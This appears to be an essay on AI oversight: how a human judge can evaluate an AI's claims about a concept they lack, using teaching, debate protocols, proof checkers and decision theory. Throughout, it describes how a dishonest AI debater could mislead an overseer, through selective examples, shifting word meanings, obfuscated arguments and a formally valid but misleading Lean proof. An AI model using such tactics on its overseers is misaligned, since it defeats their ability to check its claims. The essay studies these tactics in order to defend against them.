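The lessons vary in form. *How to Write a Claim Construction Tutorial* mentions half-hour presentations by an expert for each side, slides for the judge to read before the hearing, and an independent expert whose fee the parties share. Leonard Stark, a former judge in Delaware, required a tutorial from the parties by the time they filed their opening arguments about a patent's meaning. A checklist for American judges in WIPO's *Early case management* suggests asking the parties to rank the disputed terms by how much they matter to the outcome. This is a practical way to carry out the first step of the procedure.

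The joint primer is encouraging for the third step because it requires opponents with a great deal of money at stake to agree on basic facts. But no one tests patent judges on the tutorial before they rule, so a misunderstanding may surface only when a higher court reverses the decision.

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, surveyed trial judges about how they handle patent interpretation when the appeals court was often reversing their decisions. Those reversals are poor evidence about tutorials, because losing parties are more likely to appeal close cases and the disputes concern law as well as technology. The survey recorded which procedures the judges used and did not measure how much they understood.

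### A concept that adjudicators lacked

In a patent case, the parties know the technology, but sometimes the person who needs to be understood lacks the concept too. Carmita Wood worked for eight years at Cornell University, where a professor in the nuclear physics department repeatedly made unwanted sexual advances to her, and she eventually resigned. According to the writer Susan Brownmiller, whom Willis quotes in an article on coercive control, Wood was at a loss to describe why she had left when a claims investigator asked her. Officials rejected her claim, and did so again when she challenged the decision.

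In 1975 Wood went to Lin Farley and her feminist consciousness-raising group for help. Every member had experienced the kind of behaviour Wood described. They decided to hold a public meeting about it, needed a name for the behaviour to advertise the meeting, and settled on "sexual harassment".

The philosopher Miranda Fricker made the case well known as an example of what she calls hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their own experience. *Speak No Evil* locates the gap in the understanding shared across groups, which almost anyone can draw on and expect others to follow. On that view, a group could have a good concept that doesn't help its members when they deal with an official who lacks it. An AI system that understands R is in a similar position with the overseer.

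The group arrived at the concept in roughly the order that the staged procedure recommends. They compared examples, saw what the examples had in common and then named it. But the officials had already turned Wood down before the concept had a name.

The name also had a drawback. Maitra (2018) argues in *New Words for Old Wrongs* that labels like this one help because they present an unfamiliar experience as a new instance of a wrong that people already recognise, but distort the experience for the same reason. For instance, someone who relies on the everyday meaning of "harassment" might look for persistent pestering and overlook a single serious threat. This complicates Hewitt and colleagues' case for invented words. A word with no associations avoids the distortion, but leaves the judge to learn the concept entirely from examples.

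### What a passed test can prove

Suppose the overseer has to sort at least 16 of 20 records correctly, and each record either shows R or does not. Someone who guesses will pass with a probability of

(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.6%

The five numbers count the ways of getting exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 records right. A pass is therefore good evidence that the overseer is not guessing. The test is also reasonably fair, since an overseer who sorts 90% of such records correctly will pass about 96% of the time.

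But the overseer may have learned a different concept that happens to give the same answers. Suppose that R is present whenever the warming doubles from one ten-minute period to the next, but the overseer has learned to look for tanks that have warmed by more than 20 degrees in an hour.

| Record | Degrees of warming in each ten-minute period | Total | R present? | Overseer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
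| Ten test records with R | 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 31.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Ten test records without R | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | No | No |
| The disputed tank | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 3.2 | 6.3 | Yes | No |

The overseer scores 20 out of 20 and then misjudges the only case that matters. If the pattern continues, the disputed tank will warm another 45 degrees in the next half-hour.

More test records like these would not help. Suppose each record has ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the day was hot. That makes 1,024 possible kinds of record, and a rule for recognising R must mark R as present or absent in each. Twenty different test records leave 1,004 kinds untested, so 2¹⁰⁰⁴ rules are consistent with a perfect score. Exactly half of them mark R as present in any given untested kind. People would never think of most of these rules, and a lesson can work only because the pupil finds some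 rules much more natural than others. But this preference offers little reassurance if people lack the concept R precisely because they do not find it natural.

The same problem can decide a patent case. *How to Write a Claim Construction Tutorial* gives the example of a court that interprets "mobile telephone" as a portable wireless telephone with a physical keyboard, which would exclude most modern phones. A judge who learned the term from the phones of the 1990s could have classified nearly every example correctly whether or not they thought the term required a keyboard. *Transferable XAI* (2026) warns that people may make the same error by wrongly extending explanations of AI systems to a new domain.

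The pass mark of 16 out of 20 creates another weakness. If four of the records show R at an early stage, an overseer can misjudge all four and still pass. The examiner should grade the records that most resemble the disputed case separately, and include enough of them that guessing is unlikely to succeed. An overseer who guessed would get four such records all right one time in 16, but eight only one time in 256.

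### Dishonest teachers and rival teachers

A dishonest teacher could teach the overseer the 20-degree rule without lying, just by leaving out tanks at an early stage from a set of real, correctly labelled examples. A system that tracked its pupil's misconceptions, as *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* recommends, would predict which wrong rule the pupil was about to adopt. It could then propose a test that the wrong rule would pass.

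Requiring both debaters to accept the examples may even make this easier, because the debater for continuing could reject every early record by claiming that the inspectors had made a mistake. A safer rule would be to include the record of any tank that later burst because of R, whether or not the debaters accept it.

A rival teacher can undo much of the deception. The debater for shutdown knows that the disputed tank is at an early stage and can add past records like it. An overseer who relies on the 20-degree rule will mislabel those records and discover that the rule is faulty. As long as the labels are correct, extra records can eliminate only wrong concepts, because the right concept fits every record. If the overseer starts with 32 possible concepts and each new record rules out half of the remaining ones, five records are enough to identify the right one.

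The rival first has to work out what the overseer has misunderstood, which it could do by asking the overseer to explain R or judge some borderline cases. The overseer could also ask questions. Schut and colleagues suggest that chess players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. Similarly, an overseer could invent a record and ask both debaters whether it shows R. If they disagree, the overseer has found a case that the lesson left unclear.

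Rivalry is less effective when no past case resembles the disputed one. If today's tank is the first of its size, there may be no record with a known answer that could show which of the two rules is right. The debaters will argue about how the concept applies to large tanks, and each will favour the version that suits its side. By then, the overseer at least knows that there are two versions.

A dishonest debater can also waste the judge's time with hundreds of genuine but obscure records, so the teaching needs a limit. The two debaters may also share a blind spot. Gemma and Gemini both understood "lack" as a request for brevity, so two AI debaters might both find an explanation clear when it would mislead any human judge.

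The chess trial had a single teacher with no reason to deceive anyone, so it provides no evidence about teaching by rivals. The nearest evidence comes from Levett and Kovera's mock jurors, who became more sceptical after hearing an opposing expert but no better at spotting flawed research. Unlike those jurors, an overseer in the staged procedure would have the advantage of learning from the test which of their own answers were wrong.

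### Time, and concepts that may not be teachable

Whether a lesson is worth the judge's time depends mostly on how often the concept comes up. Suppose the judge needs four hours to learn R and take the test. That works out to six minutes per dispute if R matters in forty disputes a year, but four hours if it matters in only one.

Prerequisites can multiply the teaching time. If R depends on three unfamiliar concepts and each of those depends on two more, the overseer needs ten lessons, or 40 hours. Misunderstandings also accumulate. If the overseer has an independent 90% chance of grasping each of the ten concepts, the chance of grasping them all is only 35%. Testing after every lesson would catch most failures, but repeated attempts weaken the test. Someone who guesses on ten different versions of a test has about a 6% chance of passing at least one.

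Teaching judges new concepts takes less work if people can teach one another. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that a strategy discovered by a machine will spread through a population only if people can see that it is better, learn it and pass it on. According to the paper, AlphaGo and AlphaZero have given people new intuitions about the games they play, but AlphaFold's discoveries about proteins have not yet done the same for scientists. This may be because players can follow a game-playing program's whole plan move by move, whereas AlphaFold provides only a protein's final shape.

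The chess trial suggests that people can learn a concept that nobody can put into words. An overseer might therefore be able to learn R from an AI system that learned it from experience and cannot define it. But the pupils in the trial were among the top 0.004% of ranked players. Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected that only top experts could learn such concepts, and they think other people might need different teaching methods. Whether a concept is teachable therefore depends partly on who the judge is. A plant could reduce the number of lessons needed by appointing an overseer who already knows some chemistry.

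It is hard to predict which concepts will be too difficult. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. The drop shows that the network moves away from human concepts as it computes its move. People might still be able to learn some of the concepts that replace them, since those that Schut and colleagues taught also came from late layers of AlphaZero.

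The grandmasters failed to improve on five of the thirteen concepts, even though an AI student had learned all of them. Those concepts may have been unteachable, or the second set of puzzles may just have been harder, since there were only four puzzles per concept before and after. A version of R spread across thousands of sensor readings would be even harder to teach, because a person could hardly take in one example. Finding a simpler way to present it might require new science, which, as Christiano and colleagues argued about the vault, could take far more resources than training the network that found the pattern.

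## Breaking a dispute into concepts the judge already has

Teaching the judge a missing concept takes time, and some concepts may be impossible to teach. Debaters can instead try to argue without the concept by using decomposition. A debater replaces one claim with simpler claims that together imply it, then breaks those down in turn, until the judge can decide each remaining claim directly.

### Checking a step without knowing the words

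Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the proof is wrong and that its first mistake is a particular lemma (a minor result on the way to a larger one) on page 1,729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge does not know most of the words, so the debaters narrow the dispute until it concerns a single inference. In slightly simplified form, it is:

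1. The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of the forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. A functor has only one left adjoint.
4. So there is only one free functor from sets to groups.

The terms come from category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the mappings between them. Alice accepts the first three statements and rejects the fourth. The judge can see that she is wrong because the argument has the same form as one about a royal family: the heir is the eldest child of the monarch, there is only one monarch, and a person has only one eldest child, so there is only one heir. Anyone who accepts the first three statements has to accept the fourth, whatever the words mean.

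Alice cannot switch to disputing the third statement, because she said at the start where the first mistake was, and she loses if she changes her answer.

The judge has checked only the form of the step and takes the three premises on trust because both debaters accept them. Barnes and colleagues, who ran the physics debates at OpenAI, explicitly told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so anything both debaters accepted counted as true. The assumption can be false, but they argue that this does little harm to the debaters' incentives. If judges prefer an honest debater to any dishonest opponent, honesty is the best strategy, however judges treat a debate between two liars.

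A judge can trust the premises without knowing exactly what they mean. Mathematicians say that a functor has only one left adjoint "up to isomorphism", meaning that there may be several but they are interchangeable for mathematical purposes. If "only one" means literally one, the third statement is false, and so is the conclusion. The inference is valid on either reading, so a judge who has checked it knows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not which reading is meant.

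The same method could work for the chemical plant. If both debaters accept that R is under way in this tank and that a tank with R will burst, the overseer can conclude that this tank will burst, even with no idea what R is. But the debater for continuing will deny that R is under way. The debater for shutdown then has to break that premise down into claims in familiar terms, such as "the tank warmed twice as much in the last ten minutes as in the ten before".

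### Can people follow every step of some argument?

Decomposition depends on the factored cognition hypothesis. Barnes and Christiano describe it in *Debate update* as the claim that a large share of what a model knows can be supported by an argument, perhaps an enormous one, in which a person could understand each step. The person does not have to grasp the whole argument, and the argument does not have to resemble how the model reached its answer.

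A related training method, amplification, depends on the same hypothesis. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers into a reply that the system learns from. Irving and colleagues see one advantage for debate, which is that amplification in its basic form needs people to think of good subquestions, or a model that imitates people who do. An overseer who has never thought of R will not ask about it, but in a debate the AI system can raise R itself and propose how to break the claim down.

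The hypothesis is least plausible for knowledge that comes from experience. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge reached by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge generalised from data, and say that debate mainly verifies the first kind. If the AI system recognises R only as a pattern across thousands of sensor readings, there may be no chain of simple steps that leads to "R is under way".

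### One phrase with two meanings

Short claims lose the context that fixed their meaning, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, a debater claims there are five primes up to 10, three of them up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between" includes 5, both smaller counts are right, but adding them counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong. The debater can choose whichever meaning defends the part under attack.

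Their physics debates included a harder case, in which an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. When the air escapes, the water level stays the same, but the dishonest debater argues that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

Some invented numbers show where the trick is. The iceberg has 100 litres of ice weighing 92 kilograms. Its 20-litre bubble, below the waterline, fills with water when the air escapes. A floating iceberg displaces its own weight of water, and a litre of water weighs a kilogram, so this one displaces 92 litres both before and after the bubble fills.

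| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before the air escapes | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase raise the water? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice and air below the waterline | 92 litres | 92 litres | No | Yes |
| Ice alone below the waterline | 72 litres | 92 litres | Yes | No |

The argument works only if the displacement increases and that increase raises the water, but neither meaning of the phrase makes both true. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the opponent says the phrase meant the ice alone. If the honest debater denies that the water will spill, the opponent says the phrase meant the ice and the air.

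The judge cannot simply rule against anyone who uses an ambiguous phrase, because honest debaters use them too. Arguments in these debates were limited to 250 characters, and honest debaters could sometimes explain the switch in meaning in that space, but not reliably. Barnes and colleagues expected more trouble with less familiar concepts, since displacement is fairly easy to understand.

An overseer who lacks a concept may not notice when a debater switches between two meanings of a word. Suppose the debater for continuing argues that the tank is warming normally and that tanks which warm normally are safe. "Normally" could mean "as tanks have warmed on past shifts", which makes the first claim true, because R was under way on some of those shifts. It could also mean "as tanks warm when nothing is wrong", which makes the second claim true and the first false. An overseer who doesn't understand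 R doesn't know that past shifts were of two kinds, so they have only one idea of normal warming and no reason to ask which meaning the debater intends.

### Questioning copies of a debater

Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy a short question. The copy has no access to anything said since it was saved, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit the later debate. The opponent may ask the same question about ten times and show the judge one of the answers, so the judge spends no time on the rest.

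In the iceberg debate, the honest side would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The next move depends on the reply:

- If the copies usually say "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from a larger displacement to a spill.
- If they usually say "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that this volume has grown.
- If they give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.
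- If they refuse to answer, the honest debater rephrases the question and then quotes the refusal as evidence of evasion.

Barnes and colleagues expected cross-examination to help because it makes a debater commit to the details of an argument before knowing which part the opponent will attack. They also had a theoretical reason, which is that cross-examination in theory extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The original theorem stops at PSPACE partly because the judge cannot read a description longer than the debate. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask for one small detail of a huge object and hold the opponent to the answer.

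The method is promising for a judge who lacks a concept, because a person can recognise a contradiction without understanding its subject. Suppose the honest debater asks copies of the opponent whether "normal" past shifts include those with R. If one copy says yes and another says no, the overseer can see that the opponent is using "normal" inconsistently. If every copy says yes, the honest debater can show that some of those "normal" shifts ended with a burst tank, which the overseer understands.

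Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes, such as a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. They also suspected that AI debaters trained this way might never settle into stable behaviour, because each would have to coordinate with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy. Holland and colleagues also call their protocol "cross-examination", but it involves no copies.

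### The price of simple words

Cross-examination works when the honest debater knows what is wrong with the opponent's argument. The honest debater may not know this when the argument is very long, and arguments tend to become long when a debater has to avoid the expert's vocabulary.

An expert's concepts make arguments shorter. To a chemist, "This tank is going autocatalytic" is a complete argument for shutdown. Suppose that for the overseer, the claim must be broken into four simpler ones, each of those into four more, and so on through six layers. The bottom layer then contains 4⁶ = 4,096 claims.

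The number of leaves is not an obstacle in itself if the opponent knows where the flaw is. They can get from the top of the argument to the faulty leaf in six choices, and the judge has to decide only that leaf. The earlier debate about counting primes worked this way, because Bob could always tell which half of the range had the wrong count. An opponent who has to guess at all six choices will reach a single faulty leaf only once in 4,096 attempts on average.

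Spot checks by the judge do little better. If an argument has one flaw in 1,000 steps, checking 10 steps at random finds it 1% of the time. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding it.

It is also not enough for the judge to be fairly sure of each step. If the judge is 99.9% sure of each of the 4,096 leaf claims, and errors in the claims are independent, the chance that all the claims are true is less than 2%. Barnes and Christiano met this problem on a smaller scale when they wrote out honest arguments for two physics questions. With less than half of each argument expanded, there were already about 30 claims, and a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

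Translating an argument into simple words also removes clues about where a mistake might be. Barnes remarks in a comment on *Debate update* that an experienced physicist may distrust an argument because it approaches the problem awkwardly. That distrust comes from having solved many other problems. The physicist may be right but unable to give a reason that a layperson could check.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

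Barnes and Christiano call the resulting failure the obfuscated argument problem. An obfuscated argument is long, depends on nearly all of its steps, and has a few flaws. Both debaters know its conclusion is wrong, but neither can locate a flaw.

Barnes ran into an early example while playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to show that one jet would go further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

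An honest debater in this position can tell the judge only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound.

| | Flawed argument, honest critic | Sound argument, dishonest critic |
|---|---|---|
| What the critic tells the judge | There is a mistake somewhere | There is a mistake somewhere |
| What a spot check finds | Nearly always a correct step | Always a correct step |
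| What the judge should do | Reject the argument | Accept the argument |

The judge cannot tell these cases apart without checking a large part of the argument. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could produce a flawed argument of this kind for every physics question they studied. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument.

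This result matters more when the judge has fewer concepts, because the arguments must then be longer. It also gives a reason to combine decomposition with teaching. If the overseer first learned the terms that the argument about R reaches after three layers, the unfolding could stop there, at 64 leaf claims instead of 4,096. Ten random checks would then find a single flaw about 16% of the time instead of 0.2%. Many of the 64 claims would probably share the same few terms, so the teaching might be quite short.

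### Letting the critic be uncertain

The main theoretical reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), changes the critic's task by giving the debaters different roles. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of her claims is to be true, and does not have to find her mistake.

A debate goes as follows:

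1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability for it.
2. Alice says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Bob's new figures imply a probability for the main claim. Alice gains if it differs from his earlier one in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
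5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round, and again says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
6. In the last round, the judge decides the remaining claim directly, and this verdict replaces Bob's new figures in the comparison.

Suppose Bob gives the last claim a probability of 0.6 and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.4 if the judge finds the claim true and loses 0.6 if the judge finds it false. If Bob's figure is accurate, her average gain is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. She can expect to gain only if she knows something about the claim that Bob's figure does not reflect.

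This removes the advantage of an obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice's false claim rests on four subclaims, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to choose one to attack, and three times out of four he would choose a true one. Now he can give each subclaim a probability of 75% and add that they are not all true. Alice cannot correct him because she does not know which is wrong either. She also receives a reward at the start based on how probable Bob finds her answer, so she will earn very little of it if they both know that her conclusion is false.

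But Bob could also try this against a sound argument, by casting a little doubt on every step. If an argument needs all of its steps, small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion, and no single estimate will be far enough wrong for Alice to profit much. The method therefore requires stability. Suppose somebody changes the correct answers to the subclaims at random, and each answer has a probability of at most ε of changing. The argument is stable with parameter ρ if, for every ε,

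P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

The smaller ρ is, the sturdier the argument. An argument that needs all four of its premises has a ρ of 4, because changing one premise at random always changes the conclusion, but each premise has only a 1/4 chance of being the one changed. An argument that needs 99 premises has a ρ of 99. ρ can be much smaller when many pieces of evidence each add some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, where two thirds of the studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is about 4, even with hundreds of studies.

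They prove two main results. First, an honest Alice who can give a stable argument and knows the answers to her own subclaims earns a positive average reward whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to what her truthful answers earn, without needing vastly more computation than she does. The second result holds even if her arguments are unstable. Alice therefore gains little by being dishonest, but some true claims will lose because nobody can find a stable argument for them.

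The guarantees cover only average rewards over many questions, so the verdict on any one question may be wrong. The bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

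Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it solved her original problem. In comments beneath *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she says she wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones when both are long and delicate, whereas the new method rejects both. She thinks honest debaters may usually be able to find a compact and stable argument for what they know, and those in her experiments may simply have used poor tactics. But she sees likely exceptions, such as a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. Irving agreed and hoped for more experiments with people.

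### How many checks an argument needs

The follow-up *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplifies the method and shows how far this approach can go. In its protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he shows that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that one. At the end, the judge decides a single leaf claim.

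Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's claims is false. If her main claim is false, each random choice has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another false claim. Over d layers, the chance of reaching a false leaf is at least 1/ρᵈ, so about ρᵈ debates will usually expose her. This guarantee applies to each individual question, unlike those of the earlier protocol, and honesty is Alice's best strategy whatever Bob does.

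| Alice's argument | Leaf claims | Debates needed on average to catch a false claim, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim needs all 4 of its premises, 6 layers | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Each claim needs a majority of 99 studies, and she says 66 agree, 2 layers | 9,801 | 15 |
| Each claim needs a majority of 99 studies, and she says 50 agree, 2 layers | 9,801 | 2,500 |

The first row shows that the protocol saves nothing when an argument needs every step. Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol could do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers one question at a time, because any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ answers from the judge. They think this suggests that further progress depends on dropping the black-box assumption, but they doubt that anyone could read the workings of human judgement like a program.

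Teaching the judge some of the intermediate concepts is a more modest way around the limit, because the bound applies to a particular set of leaf claims, and a judge who knows those concepts needs fewer layers.

The debater can also look for an argument that a few errors would not overturn. The debater for shutdown might list the 99 past shifts whose readings most resemble today's and say that the tank burst on 66 of them, instead of deriving the danger from the chemistry of R. The overseer knows what a burst tank is. If the tank really burst on fewer than half of the 99 shifts, at least 17 of the 66 claimed bursts must be false, and checking ten of the 66 at random would expose a false one about 96% of the time. Ten checks of the 1,000-step argument found a flaw only 1% of the time.

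This argument replaces R with a measure of resemblance, which the debater for continuing can dispute. That debater might compare shifts by the weather instead, and list 99 on which hardly any tanks burst. Past shifts may show that one measure predicts bursts better than the other. If they don't, the judge needs some idea of which readings matter to choose between the two lists, and an understanding of R would provide that.

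### Where the missing concept comes back

All these protocols still depend on the judge to decide the leaf claims and to confirm that the subclaims, if true, support the claim above them.

In the theorems, an agreed rule such as "the claim is true if most of these studies are sound and support it" does the second job. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify this rule for each breakdown. The rule is allowed to reject a breakdown that is hard to verify, even if it is correct, and the debater who proposed it loses. This has the same effect as counting a "?" from the plant's overseer against whoever asserts R. Alice may know how to break "R is under way" into simple measurements, but if the overseer cannot see why those measurements amount to R, her argument fails at the first step.

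Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist whenever a claim has enough independent pieces of evidence, and they ask whether a human judge can tell that the pieces are independent. Twenty sensors that show a rising temperature look like strong evidence, but not if they all share one faulty circuit, which the overseer could check for. Without knowing what R does, the overseer would find it much harder to judge whether twenty different symptoms of R are independent signs or all effects of a hot afternoon.

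Errors caused by a missing concept are also systematic, and decomposition does not correct them. One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always misjudged certain kinds of claims. Irving replied that one can think of debate as a faster way to evaluate an enormous argument that people could in principle check in full. If human error would make the full check unreliable, we cannot rely on debate to correct that error.

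### Proofs that a computer checks

Long arguments depend on every step more often in mathematics than in any other field, but mathematicians no longer have to check the steps themselves. They can write statements and proofs in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to verify each inference. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its AI models, many with Lean proofs.

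A proof checker can check every step of an argument, whether it has 4,096 steps or millions. This removes the need for spot checks or an opponent who knows where to look, and an obfuscated argument fails at its first invalid step. Proof checkers therefore handle the kind of argument that the debate protocols handle worst. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for their mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

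The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot confirm that the statement matches what somebody meant. In the example about functors, the debaters would have to specify in Lean whether "only one" meant literally one or one up to isomorphism. That removes the ambiguity, but a judge who does not know the difference cannot tell which version answers the original question. To find out, the judge would have to work through the definitions behind each term, and then the definitions behind those.

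Statements in familiar words can also mislead. Suppose an AI system offers the overseer a Lean proof that the tank's safety margin is never negative. It defines the margin as 90 minus the temperature in whole degrees, and treats both as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers so that the result is never below zero, so 90 − 120 equals 0. The theorem is therefore true of every tank, including one at 120 degrees, so the proof is valid but doesn't show that the tank is safe.

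A debate could deal with this easily. An opponent would only have to ask what the margin is at 120 degrees, and the overseer would see that 0 is wrong. The overseer already has the concept of a safety margin and only overlooked a detail of its definition, so one example is enough.

R is harder to catch this way. Suppose the AI system proves that the tank will stay below 90 degrees, using equations that describe the pump, the coolant and the weather but leave out R. The overseer reads the statement carefully and finds everything they know to matter. An opponent can point out that an equation is missing, but the overseer must then decide whether that equation describes anything real, which Lean cannot check.

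## Deciding when the judge still does not understand

Suppose the overseer of the chemical plant has taken the course on R and failed the test, and every attempt to break the dispute into simpler claims has ended in a claim the overseer cannot judge. The decision is due in ten minutes. The overseer still has no idea what R is, but now has good reason to think their list of contingencies is incomplete.

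### Knowing that something is missing

Economists call this awareness of unawareness. A person cannot name the possibility they have missed, but they can believe that there is one and act on that belief. Schipper (2010), in *Revealed Unawareness*, describes how somebody without this suspicion would behave. A person who is buying a firm can choose among three contracts that differ only in how they treat a possible lawsuit:

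- The buyer bears the cost of the lawsuit.
- The seller bears the cost.
- The seller bears the cost, and the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit happens.

A buyer who is sure there will be no lawsuit will avoid the contract with the extra payment, because they would expect to make it. A buyer who is unaware that a lawsuit is possible doesn't think about any of these clauses and is indifferent among the three contracts. A buyer who suspects they have missed something might instead ask for a clause that makes the seller pay for any liability the contract doesn't mention.

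In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) add a similar clause to decision theory. Their list of consequences includes x, meaning "none of the above". In their example, a patient chooses between two medications, each of which may succeed, fail or have a long-term side effect that nobody has foreseen (x). A state combines one outcome for each medication, so there are nine states, and the patient can fully describe only the four that do not involve x. The patient assigns a probability to the states that involve x, and gives x itself a value, which Karni and Vierø call the "utility of the unknown". This value is lower for people who fear the unknown than for people who find it exciting.

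A discovery can make the catch-all smaller or larger. As explorers mapped the Earth, fewer regions remained unknown. But when scientists discovered the structure of DNA, they found new questions, and people realised they knew less than they had thought. An overseer who has just heard of R could likewise conclude that the list is probably missing other things.

### How likely must an unlisted danger be?

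The plant is a fairly easy case, because the missing contingency has a familiar result. The overseer knows what a plant failure is, values it at −100, and lacks only the concept of what might cause it. Let r be the probability that the plant fails for a reason that is not on the list. If the listed contingencies keep their old ratio, as reverse Bayesianism requires, continuing is worth

4.5(1 − r) − 100r = 4.5 − 104.5r

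Shutting down is worth 0, so it is the better choice when r is above 4.5/104.5, or about 4.3%. The overseer can decide correctly without understanding R if they know whether r is above 4.3%.

Critics of the catch-all doubt that anyone can know this. In a discussion with Leonard Savage published in 1962, which appears in *The "catch-all" factor* (2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard said that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if the list includes every hypothesis that might explain the data, and that nobody can ever write such a list. Adding "something else" formally completes the list, but "something else" makes no predictions. If the pump's housing runs warm, the overseer can say how often a faulty pump would cause that but not how often "something else" would, so they don't know whether the warm housing should raise or lower r.

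Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, therefore give the catch-all a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When somebody proposes a new theory, Wenmackers and Romeijn split the catch-all into that theory and a new catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a medical example, in which discovering a disease adds an explicit hypothesis about the cause of patients' symptoms. Using a set avoids false precision, but it may leave the overseer unable to decide. If r could be anything from 1% to 10%, the value of continuing could range from about +3.5 to about −6.

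*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* argues that the possibilities people know about barely constrain how to model the ones they don't. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* replies to this line of argument that unawareness is really a limit on how much a person can compute, and that what remains is ordinary uncertainty, which precise probabilities suit well. The reply is persuasive when an overseer has overlooked the coolant and the solvent, because more thought would have turned up the danger, but less so when the overseer has no concept of R, since more thought alone might never supply it.

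Past surprises are probably the best guide to r. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, observe that people seem to learn which situations are more likely to involve possibilities they have missed. If 20 out of 1,000 shifts at similar plants ended in a failure that nobody on duty had listed, 2% is a reasonable starting value, but there is no such history for the first plant of its kind.

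The catch-all is even harder to value when the result is unfamiliar as well as the cause. With r at 2%, the overseer should continue if they value the unknown result at −200 and shut down if they value it at −250. Karni and Vierø's model can represent either attitude but does not determine which is right.

### Disliking what one does not understand

*A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2018) models unawareness without a catch-all. The person knows that the listed states do not settle how well an action will turn out. For example, an oil trader can think of only two relevant contingencies, peace or war in the Middle East. She thinks a barrel could end up costing anywhere from $70 to $115 in peace, and from $85 to $130 in war. For the plant, this would mean treating "well" as a state in which continuing usually yields +10 but occasionally yields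 −100. That is accurate, since "well" covers shifts with R and shifts without it. But the overseer still needs probabilities for the two results, so the difficulty of estimating r remains.

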